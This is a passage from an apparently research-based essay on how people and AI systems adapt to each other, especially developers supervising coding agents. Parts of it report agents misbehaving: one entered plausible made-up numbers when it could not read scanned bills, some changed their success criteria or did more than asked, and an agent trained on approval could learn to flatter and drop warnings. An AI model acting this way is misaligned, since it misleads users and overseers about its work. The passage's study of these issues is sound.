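Edits can mislead a system about a user's preferences, though, because people leave in things they would not have written themselves. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives the example of a simulated user who wanted a text about hot dogs in a style for young children. The system wrote its draft as a question and answer. The user rewrote it for children but kept that format, which was not part of the preference. A system that learned from this edit could conclude that the user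 liked the format, which the system itself had introduced by mistake.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how well a draft fits a user's preference. The same paper gives an example of two short poems about hot dogs that fit the preference equally well and a plain sentence that doesn't. By a standard count of edits, the first poem is 17 changes from the second poem but only 16 from the sentence. Samples that people wrote without seeing a draft aren't influenced by one, but a developer who always starts from the agent's code will have fewer and fewer of them.

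### Leading a partner or giving way

A person may also prefer a worse way of doing a task because she lacks information the robot has. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a robot that follows its partner's preference from one that tries to guide the partner towards a better way of doing the task. In mutual adaptation, the robot estimates how willing its partner is to change, then decides whether to guide her or follow her preference.

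Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) tested this in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, using a task in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forward. A partner who doesn't know this may want to turn the table the other way. If the two turn it in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

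The model describes each person by a number α, her adaptability. When she and the robot are following different plans, she switches to the robot's plan with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. The robot can't observe α, so it assigns a probability to each of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates these probabilities after each step.

In a simplified version, the robot starts by giving each of five values of α a probability of 0.2. If the person sticks to her plan once, the robot multiplies each probability by 1 − α and rescales them to add up to 1. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If she sticks to her plan again, it falls to about 0.17. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It keeps pushing its own plan while she seems likely enough to follow, and otherwise gives way so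 that they can finish.

The length of the robot's memory also matters. In a pilot study, the robot's model assumed that people reacted only to the previous step. In 23 percent of the runs, the person and the robot kept swapping plans, like two pedestrians who both step aside in the same direction. When the person went back to her original plan, the robot interpreted this as adapting. The researchers lengthened the memory to three steps for the main experiment.

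In that experiment, 69 people who initially preferred the worse direction did the task online by clicking buttons and watching videos. With the mutually adapting robot, 57 percent ended up using the robot's plan, compared with 26 percent for a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. People rated the mutually adapting robot about as trustworthy as the one that learned their preference, and more trustworthy than a third robot that never gave way.

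Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, then had 51 people steer a real robot arm with a joystick to clear away two bottles. Because the robot here could have ignored the joystick, the researchers penalized it for disagreeing with the person. It earned 11 points for starting with the better bottle and 10 for starting with the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step in which it openly disagreed. About three steps of disagreement would cancel the better bottle's one-point advantage.

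Twelve of the 16 people who worked with the mutually adapting robot chose the better bottle in at least one of three trials, and nine chose it in the last trial. When the robot always followed the person, 15 of 17 people chose the worse bottle every time. That robot performed worst of the three in the experiment, and people did not trust it significantly more than the mutually adapting one.

Both experiments were set up so that the robot was right. For the joystick task, the researchers asked each person which bottle to take first and then defined the other bottle as the better choice. A coding agent that argues for a different database could be wrong, and the same method would then steer the most accommodating developers towards a worse design.

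People also responded to the robot's willingness to give way. When 43 people repeated the table task, those who had held out the first time trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13 percent switched to its plan in the second part. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to get past the robot in a hallway. Of those who had held out with the table, 79 percent also held out in the hallway, compared with half of those who had adapted. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

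The researchers think people had learned from the robot's behavior to expect it to yield. Comments like this one support that explanation, although some people may just be more stubborn than others, which would produce a similar pattern. A developer could learn to expect the same of an agent that always drops its objection the second time she asks.

### Who should decide what to delegate

With most AI agents, the person chooses which tasks to hand over. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested whether people are good at this. Participants chose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, and earned five cents per correct answer. Some were told how accurate an AI system was and could delegate any photograph to it. In another condition, the AI delegated photographs to people.

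| Who did the work | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than the AI. The AI used a rough version of learning to defer, handing a photograph to a person whenever its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone. The combined result was worse than the AI's alone for only three of the 146 people paired with it in this way.

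In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues looked for the reason. They advised one group to delegate every photograph unless its members were certain of the answer. Delegation rose from 13 to 34 percent, so people were willing to use the AI, but accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 76.7 percent, which was not a significant improvement. For another group, the software delegated automatically whenever a person reported being less than certain. That group reached 77.5 percent accuracy, about the same as the AI alone.

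People delegated the photographs that felt hard to them to the AI. That feeling was a good guide to the difficulty of the easier photographs, but it had no reliable connection with the difficulty of those that fewer than 70 percent of people got right. Delegating the hard photographs was a sensible rule, but people misjudged their own ability. In a further experiment, showing people the correct answer and the AI's answer after each photograph didn't change how much they delegated.

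This is good evidence that people can delegate badly even when they are willing and have a sound rule, but weaker evidence that an AI agent should decide instead. The researchers calculated the 87 percent afterwards, from people who had labelled all 100 photographs, so nobody worked through only the cases that the AI found hard. The AI's confidence was also unusually accurate, as it correctly predicted that it would get about 77 of the photographs right.

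The AI still gained from delegating when the researchers blurred the photographs and its own accuracy fell to 54 percent. But language models may be worse at estimating their own reliability. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) report in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* that Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models were strongly overconfident when asked to express confidence. An overconfident coding agent would try to fix bugs that it should have passed to a person.

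A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to flag requests it is likely to get wrong and leave the decision to the developer. She would keep her authority over the work and have better information than her own sense of difficulty. Unlike workload-triggered switching, this approach would also show her more of the bugs that are hard for the agent.

### Whether the combination does better

The results for people who could delegate in Fügener's experiment are consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Moghaddam and Alipour summarise. In those experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

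Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. If a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, the AI 90 percent and the two together 87 percent, the AI has helped the doctor but the doctor has made the AI's results worse. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that AI assistance is useless to people. It also covers systems older than today's agents, so its average doesn't estimate how well developers now do with coding agents. As models improve, though, the AI is more often the better of the two, and a person can improve on its results only by adding something it lacks.

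Later work in medicine has found much the same. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, a 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians and AI together essentially never reached their full potential. Clinicians did better when they worked with the AI from the start than when they saw its advice only after making their own assessment, and senior clinicians gained almost nothing from the later advice.

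Moghaddam and Alipour also conclude that explaining the AI's answers doesn't close the gap by itself, but that support aimed at a particular person and moment sometimes can. That is encouraging for adaptive systems, though the evidence is still thin. The photograph experiment suggests that some of the gains could come from how cases are assigned, because its 10-point improvement over the AI alone depended entirely on this.

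### How often anyone adapts

Moghaddam and Alipour classified 50 works on human-AI collaboration by who adapted to whom.

| Who adapted | Works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI to people | 8 | Learning preferences from edits |
| People to AI | 12 | People learning how an AI system behaves from a description of it |
| Both | 7 | A person and a virtual robot in a simulated search and rescue |
| Nobody | 23 | Studies of a single decision or session |

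In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) studied a search-and-rescue setting, looking for recurring behaviour that indicates a person and a robot are learning from each other.

Only 11 of the 50 works covered more than a single episode of people working with AI, so most could not have detected changes that take weeks. A one-hour experiment, for example, would not show whether a developer changes her whole routine over six months. The designs of the 23 works in the last row left no room for adaptation, so their results don't show that people in similar jobs fail to adapt.

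The counts also depend heavily on which works the reviewers chose. They started with 124 candidates and stopped searching when new ones no longer added categories to their classification. They wanted to cover the range of methods, not the whole literature. The 50 works they chose do not include the robot experiments by Nikolaidis and colleagues. For *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) searched specifically for mutual adaptation, and about 84 percent of the papers they reviewed described it.

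Neither figure estimates how often people and AI adapt to each other at work. Such an estimate would require a representative sample of workplaces and months of observation. The 50-work review is useful mainly because it shows how rarely researchers have looked for adaptation in both directions, even in a literature about adaptive collaboration. Changes that workers make to their own routines are easier to see in field studies and usage data.

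### When adjusting becomes agreeing

A system that learns from a person's approval may learn to agree with her. Agreeing is a form of adaptation, but the system may adapt to her mistakes as well as her needs. If a developer accepts code that looks tidy and rejects warnings that annoy her, an agent trained on those reactions could learn to write tidy code and stop warning her.

Learning to defer is partly protected against this, because its training compares both the model's answers and the person's with the correct ones. Approvals and edits, by contrast, record only what the person noticed and cared about. When she leaves a line unchanged, she may have checked it and liked it, or she may have missed a bug.

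The joystick experiment offers indirect evidence. The robot that always followed the person produced the worst results, but people trusted it about as much as the robot that sometimes disagreed. A company that judged the two robots by users' trust would have little reason to choose the better one. But nobody had trained the obedient robot on approval, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly such training would push a system towards agreement.

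An agreeable agent is also harder to check, because its mistakes are the ones its user is likely to miss. Suppose a developer misses 20 percent of the bugs in her code, and an agent that reviews it independently also misses 20 percent. Together they will miss only about 4 percent. If the agent has learned to raise only the problems she would have noticed anyway, they will still miss 20 percent. She may feel more confident because a second reviewer agreed with her, although its agreement adds no information about the code.

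An agent can safely learn a developer's taste in comments and variable names from her edits. To judge whether the code works, the agent's makers need evidence that doesn't depend on her approval, such as hidden tests or bugs that customers report later. They could also check how often the agent was right when it disagreed with her, and whether it still objects after months of learning from her reactions.

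## How workers reorganise their work around agents

A developer who starts using a coding agent may hardly change how she works if she only asks it why a payment fails and then fixes the code herself. If she hands over the whole repair, she spends her time writing instructions and checking the agent's code.

### Help with one step, or the whole task

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents did the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The team hired three experienced freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and let them use any software, including AI. Four agent setups did the same tasks. The team recorded the freelancers' keystrokes, mouse actions and screens, and used a language model to group the actions of both people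 and agents into steps such as cleaning the data. This let them match one worker's steps with another's.

Freelancers who worked without AI matched one another on 84.0 percent of their steps. Those who used AI for a single step, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, matched the unaided workers on 76.8 percent, and AI sped up their work by 24.3 percent. Those who relied on AI for the whole task matched the unaided workers on 40.3 percent. They spent their time finding files, writing to the AI, and reviewing and debugging what it produced, and they worked 17.7 percent more slowly than people without AI.

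The slowdown was measured in only about three people, since about a quarter of the freelancers used AI and a quarter of those handed over whole tasks. They also chose to work this way, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less expert workers were more likely to do so. Part of the slowdown may therefore come from the workers rather than the AI. The shift in their work towards reviewing is easier to believe because it is large and other studies describe it too.

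The tools also date from 2025. Working alone, the four agents were much faster than the freelancers, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. One agent could not read some scanned bills, so it entered plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet.

A more reliable agent could make delegating a task faster than doing it alone. Suppose a repair takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, she needs 10 minutes to write the request and 20 to check the result, and half the time she needs another 80 minutes to fix a bad result. Her average is 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 minutes, which is slower than working alone. If a better agent fails only one time in ten, her average falls to 10 + 20 + 8 = 38 minutes. Checking then takes more than half of her time, so it is the obvious place to save more.

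Experiments by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, suggest that agents have started to save time. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, ten of the same developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less.

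Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the true saving is larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to measure. The 17.7 percent slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current agents. Because METR timed whole tasks, its figures don't show whether checking has become quicker.

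### A new order of work

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise an agent. Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The researchers compared the drawings with this account and ended up with seven stages.

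| Stage | What the developer does | What has changed since Sheridan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and what counts as finished | The plan is also the instruction, so she need not translate it into commands |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning and its changes to files | Little |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | A stage of its own |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs the tests and tries the feature | Used to be part of monitoring |
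| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Now comes after the work, not before it |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code herself | Used to be part of intervening |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that the agent will use next time | Supervisors used to keep the lessons in their heads |

The researchers had shown the developers Sheridan's stages before the developers drew anything, which may partly explain why the drawings resembled those stages. But the developers insisted on separating waiting from monitoring, and one said he might just watch YouTube while the agent ran.

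*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. The developers set up some controls in advance, such as a list of files the agent must never delete. They planned with the agent by asking it to draft a design, challenging the draft, and cutting the job into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent still got the task wrong, some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves and let it fill in the rest. They reviewed the results afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked.

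Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews mostly describe one well-equipped company. A larger survey gives a different impression of live monitoring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57 percent of the 203 developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The interviewees gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch. Survey respondents might also count glancing at the screen every few minutes as watching.

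The developers in the survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). Fewer did so because it was about to run a risky command (34 percent). Many of these problems start with the request, which helps explain why people put so much work into planning.

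### Putting more into words

When a request is vague, an agent may guess wrong about details that a colleague could fill in. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed compared this to planning a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might write code for exactly that trip, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. Other developers found themselves explaining things that would be obvious to a colleague, such as which programming language to use.

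Developers respond by writing instructions that read more like contracts. In the 102 Reddit threads that Park and colleagues also analysed, one person listed the files the agent could change, the behaviour to expect and the things it must not touch. Before the agent started, another defined "done" in one line as one test passing and no changes outside one file. Some tools build this into the workflow. *Waypoint* (2026) describes two, GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro, which split planning into a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks. The developer reviews each document before the agent generates the next.

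Correcting a sentence in a specification takes much less work than correcting 40 files of code. But the developer can't foresee everything, and one of Park's participants looked for the gap between intention and result during review because it only became visible then. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra planning saves more time than it takes.

Some of what developers write remains useful after the task is finished. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) analysed 331 answers from Microsoft developers about what AI let them do at work that they could not do before. Some developers described turning tacit knowledge, which people have from experience but have never written down, into context and standards for agents. An experienced developer may know which designs will cause trouble in two years, but an agent can use that knowledge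 only if she puts it into a specification, a test or a standing instruction.

Choudhuri and colleagues recommend teaching agents by example. An agent can learn more from two pieces of code, one that meets the team's standard and one that just misses it, than from a vague instruction such as "handle errors better".

Only 4.8 percent of the survey answers described building things for agents, which included writing context for them, and 2.7 percent described setting standards for agents' work. The question was about new abilities, so developers who wrote context for agents but didn't consider that a new ability had no reason to mention it. Because of this, and because only 8.9 percent of the 4,000 people invited replied, the survey is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

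Reddit users described in more detail how they turn repeated corrections into rules. One, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program that checks for the problem before anyone can save the code to the project. Another kept a file of the agent's mistakes and told the agent to add to it. An agent may follow a written rule less reliably as a long session fills up with other text, so some developers prefer a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, such as after every edit.

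With these files, a developer decides what the agent should learn and can read it later, unlike with adaptive systems that infer her preferences from her edits. New colleagues can read the files too. But the files need upkeep, because an outdated instruction can mislead the agent every time it starts work.

### Where the time goes

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. An agent can shorten the day by removing hours of typing, but leave developers with mostly difficult reading.

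People also work on other tasks while they wait for the AI. A Microsoft developer in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues used to do one thing at a time and now worked on two or three while the AI responded. Another said that a single task might be no faster, but that more work got done in the same time. People who work this way have to remember where each task stands. In Wu's survey, 58 percent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

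People also seem to spend less of their time with agents on fixing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled, to about 20 percent. Better agents may have left less to fix, or new kinds of users may have brought different work.

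### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic had a language model read the sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute every one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task. The agent took about five actions in response to a typical request from a novice and about 12 in response to one from an expert. But experts do different work. When Anthropic compared similar tasks and users, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with about 9 percent more actions. That compounds to roughly 41 percent over the four steps from novice to expert, much less than the raw difference.

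Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved the goal and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices had verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

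Understanding the problem seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can direct an agent well without being able to write the script.

But the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It judged success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly could make someone look less expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code. The division of decisions is believable, but we can't tell from the data how much of the success came from expertise.

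How workers use agents also depends on their own habits. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, including testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1 percent. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but a company that sets its rules by type of task may overlook larger differences between developers. About half of the developers sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This takes longer but may help them judge an agent's work later.

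### Shortcuts in reviewing

In Wu's survey, 69 percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had worked around this problem in several ways.

One shortcut was to check the agent's plan and assume the agent had followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but in the Reddit discussions, some agents changed the success criteria partway through or added extra work. A good plan makes a good result more likely, but the developer still has to check the result against the plan.

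Some workers also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Suppose an online shop should take a 10 percent discount off the price before adding delivery, but the agent applies it to the total. If the agent also writes the test, it may calculate the expected answer in the same wrong way. On a 50-pound order with 5 pounds for delivery, the customer should pay 50 pounds. The code charges 49.50 pounds, but the test passes because it expects the same wrong amount.

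Several of the developers saw that this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as "a complete black box". This division of labour is reasonable when a person can state every requirement as a test. It works less well for security or ease of maintenance, which are hard to capture in a finite set of tests.

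Developers also skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a function that doesn't belong, but probably not a wrong calculation inside a sensible-looking function. In Wu's survey, 51 percent of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

The riskiest shortcut was trusting the agent with unfamiliar work. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit", but he had little knowledge of Go to judge them by. Others felt more confident when two different agents agreed, which helps only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake.

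Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are right that nobody can read everything, but their interviews could not show how many faults slipped through, so they don't establish that the shortcuts are good enough. The habit could eventually produce what Choudhuri and colleagues call a "hollow orchestrator", someone who approves work she can no longer follow and loses her expertise as she does so.

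### Learning the rules of a hidden system

Workers had to adjust to opaque software before they had AI agents. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on an online labour platform that rated them with an algorithm without telling them the criteria. Rahman drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user.

These freelancers couldn't adjust to their evaluation in the usual way, by finding out what it rewarded and doing more of that. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their responses depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their scores had dropped. Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage", because both the criteria for success and the changes to them are unpredictable.

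A developer has far more power over a coding agent than a freelancer has over a rating. The agent doesn't determine whether she gets her next job, and she can inspect its work and try again. But she can't see why it succeeds or fails, just as the freelancer can't see how the rating is produced. A new model may also behave differently from the one she has learned to handle.

Freelancers and developers can both easily learn the wrong lesson. A freelancer who turns down small jobs and then sees his score rise may keep turning them down, even though the score rose for another reason. A developer might add "think carefully about rounding" to her instructions, get a good repair the next day, and keep the sentence for a year. She can test the sentence by running the same request several times with and without it. The freelancer's experiments are slower and riskier because he has only one score and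 his income depends on it.

### Adaptations that hide faults

An adaptation can make the work go better and still leave people with a false idea of what the agent can do. In one data task studied by Wang and colleagues, an agent got stuck looking for the files it needed. When a person found the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone. This is a sensible way to share the task, but if the team records only the finished spreadsheet, its manager may conclude that the agent can do the whole job.

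The anaesthetic teams with their "normal" screen hid a fault in the same way, because their routine made badly arranged equipment seem to work.

Small corrections are especially likely to go unrecorded. Developers often fix a minor fault themselves because that is faster than explaining it. Suppose an agent makes 20 repairs in a week and a developer corrects six of them before saving the code. If the project's records credit the agent with 20 successful repairs, her manager could reasonably let it work unsupervised on another project, where nobody will correct its mistakes.

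Usage statistics can also miss the work people do to fix an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's measure of verified success counts saved code and passing tests as evidence, but a developer can produce both by fixing the agent's work without the fix being recorded. The measure shows how often a person and an agent succeeded together, but a company deciding whether to remove the person needs to know how often the agent fails on its own.

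The developer can make the same correction and leave a record of it. If she adds a test that fails whenever the discount is wrong, it will catch the error if a later change brings it back. Adding a line to the file of mistakes does less to prevent a repeat, but it lets a colleague count the failures. Both take longer than fixing the code without a record, and the benefit may go mostly to other people. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu's survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

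## Why people check less as they grow used to a system

A developer who has read 200 good edits from a coding agent has less reason to read the next one closely than she had on her first day. Developers take some shortcuts in reviewing because they have too much to read, but people also check less because the system keeps working.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement, even when the suggestion is wrong. A developer who approves an agent's change to the payment code without opening the file may be complacent. If she opens it, thinks a discount calculation looks odd and decides that the agent must have had a reason, she shows automation bias.

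### How checking declines

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one edit out of 100. A developer who reads every edit will find nothing wrong in the other 99. Meanwhile, colleagues are waiting for answers and a second agent has finished another task. If her careful checks find nothing but make the feature late, her manager will notice only the delay. So she starts to read every second edit, and later every fifth.

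By then she catches one mistake in about 500 edits and misses four others. If she judges the agent by how often she catches a mistake, it seems five times as reliable as before, although it hasn't changed. That gives her a reason to read even less.

Reading less can be sensible. A check is worth the time it takes when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the edit contains a mistake, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the time lost if the mistake is missed, and c is the time the check takes.

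Suppose a worker takes 5 minutes to check an agent's edit and catches 80 percent of mistakes. When the agent edits the text on buttons, one edit in 100 is wrong, and a missed mistake takes an hour to fix later. The check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.48 minutes, far less than the 5 minutes it takes, so the worker should skip it. When the agent edits the payment code, only one edit in 1,000 is wrong, but a mistake charges customers twice and takes 200 hours to put right. The check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 12,000 = 9.6 minutes, almost twice the time it takes.

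She is unlikely to learn the difference from her own experience. If she skips the payment checks, she has an 82 percent chance of getting through 200 edits without a serious mistake. Over 1,000 edits, she saves about 83 hours of checking but loses an average of 160 hours to mistakes she would have caught. However, she saves a little time every day, while the loss comes all at once, perhaps after she has moved to another project.

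### Evidence from simulators and clinics

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed.

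People were very good at spotting malfunctions when that was their only task, and the system's reliability made no difference. Competing work therefore seems essential to the problem. The constant group also included people whose system was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability, and not only a good record, makes people less watchful. Anything that breaks the routine might then help, as a brief return to manual control did in a later experiment by the same researchers.

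People who miss more failures aren't necessarily checking less than they should, because they also have other work to do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* therefore calculates how often an ideal operator would look at the automated task. In the model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the ideal operator would, but they improved with time. That improvement doesn't fit well with the idea that they simply grew complacent.

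Automation bias affects trained professionals too. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart traces. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

Making the software more accurate reduces total errors, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that it also makes clinicians more likely to accept the errors that remain. People who verify more make fewer of these mistakes, but training them about the bias, prompting them to verify, and letting them experience failures have had little success. Some participants opened the information that showed the advice was wrong and still followed the advice. A log showing that a developer opened a file is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

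### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled the trade-off between effort and accuracy mathematically and tested the model on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter who studies an application always makes the right decision. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort of studying subtracts C. She studies the application only if, given the AI's advice, the candidate's probability of being good enough is between C and 1 − C.

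Suppose C is 0.2 and half of all candidates are good enough. If an AI that is right 75 percent of the time recommends someone, the probability that the candidate is good enough is 0.75, so the recruiter studies the application and decides correctly. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the probability is 0.85, so she accepts the recommendation and is wrong 15 percent of the time, which means she makes worse decisions with the better AI.

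Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI systems, and the instructions for those with AI stated how accurate their system was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, to get used to the task and the AI, but not on the remaining 32.

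| AI support | Correct decisions by recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| AI that was always right | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, as the model predicts. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so there is little sign that the better system made people lazier, while the weaker one made them work harder. Recruiters in all groups clicked on about the same number of sections per application, so the extra effort shows up only in the time spent.

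The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point between the two imperfect systems could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but it only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection. The better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time by itself, so the recruiters made its results worse by overruling it. The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, but these recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time on their own, so it is not clear that paying more attention would have helped them with this task.

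Collins also points out that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". The wording alone might have changed how hard people worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. The experiment is decent evidence that people adjust their effort to how good they believe an AI is, but it offers only weak support for buying a worse one.

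### What experienced users of a coding agent do

In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they turned on full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

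Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. This is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is evidence against the view that experienced users have simply stopped looking.

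But several other things could raise the interruption rate. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users can also stop a bad action by refusing it when the agent asks for permission. Suppose a new user refuses six actions and interrupts five times in 100 turns, and a year later refuses none and interrupts nine times in 100 turns. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, but she stops the agent less often, nine times instead of 11.

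Longer turns would have a similar effect. If her average turn grows from one minute to two, nine interruptions in 100 turns are fewer per minute of the agent's work than five were before.

The rise in automatic approval also has innocent explanations. Some users may simply have taken a while to change a default they never liked. The experienced users are also an unusual group and may have used the agent differently from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day.

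Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In 32 percent of the interruptions Anthropic analysed, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which looks like oversight. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A rise in interruptions could come from any of these reasons.

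### Signs of fading attention

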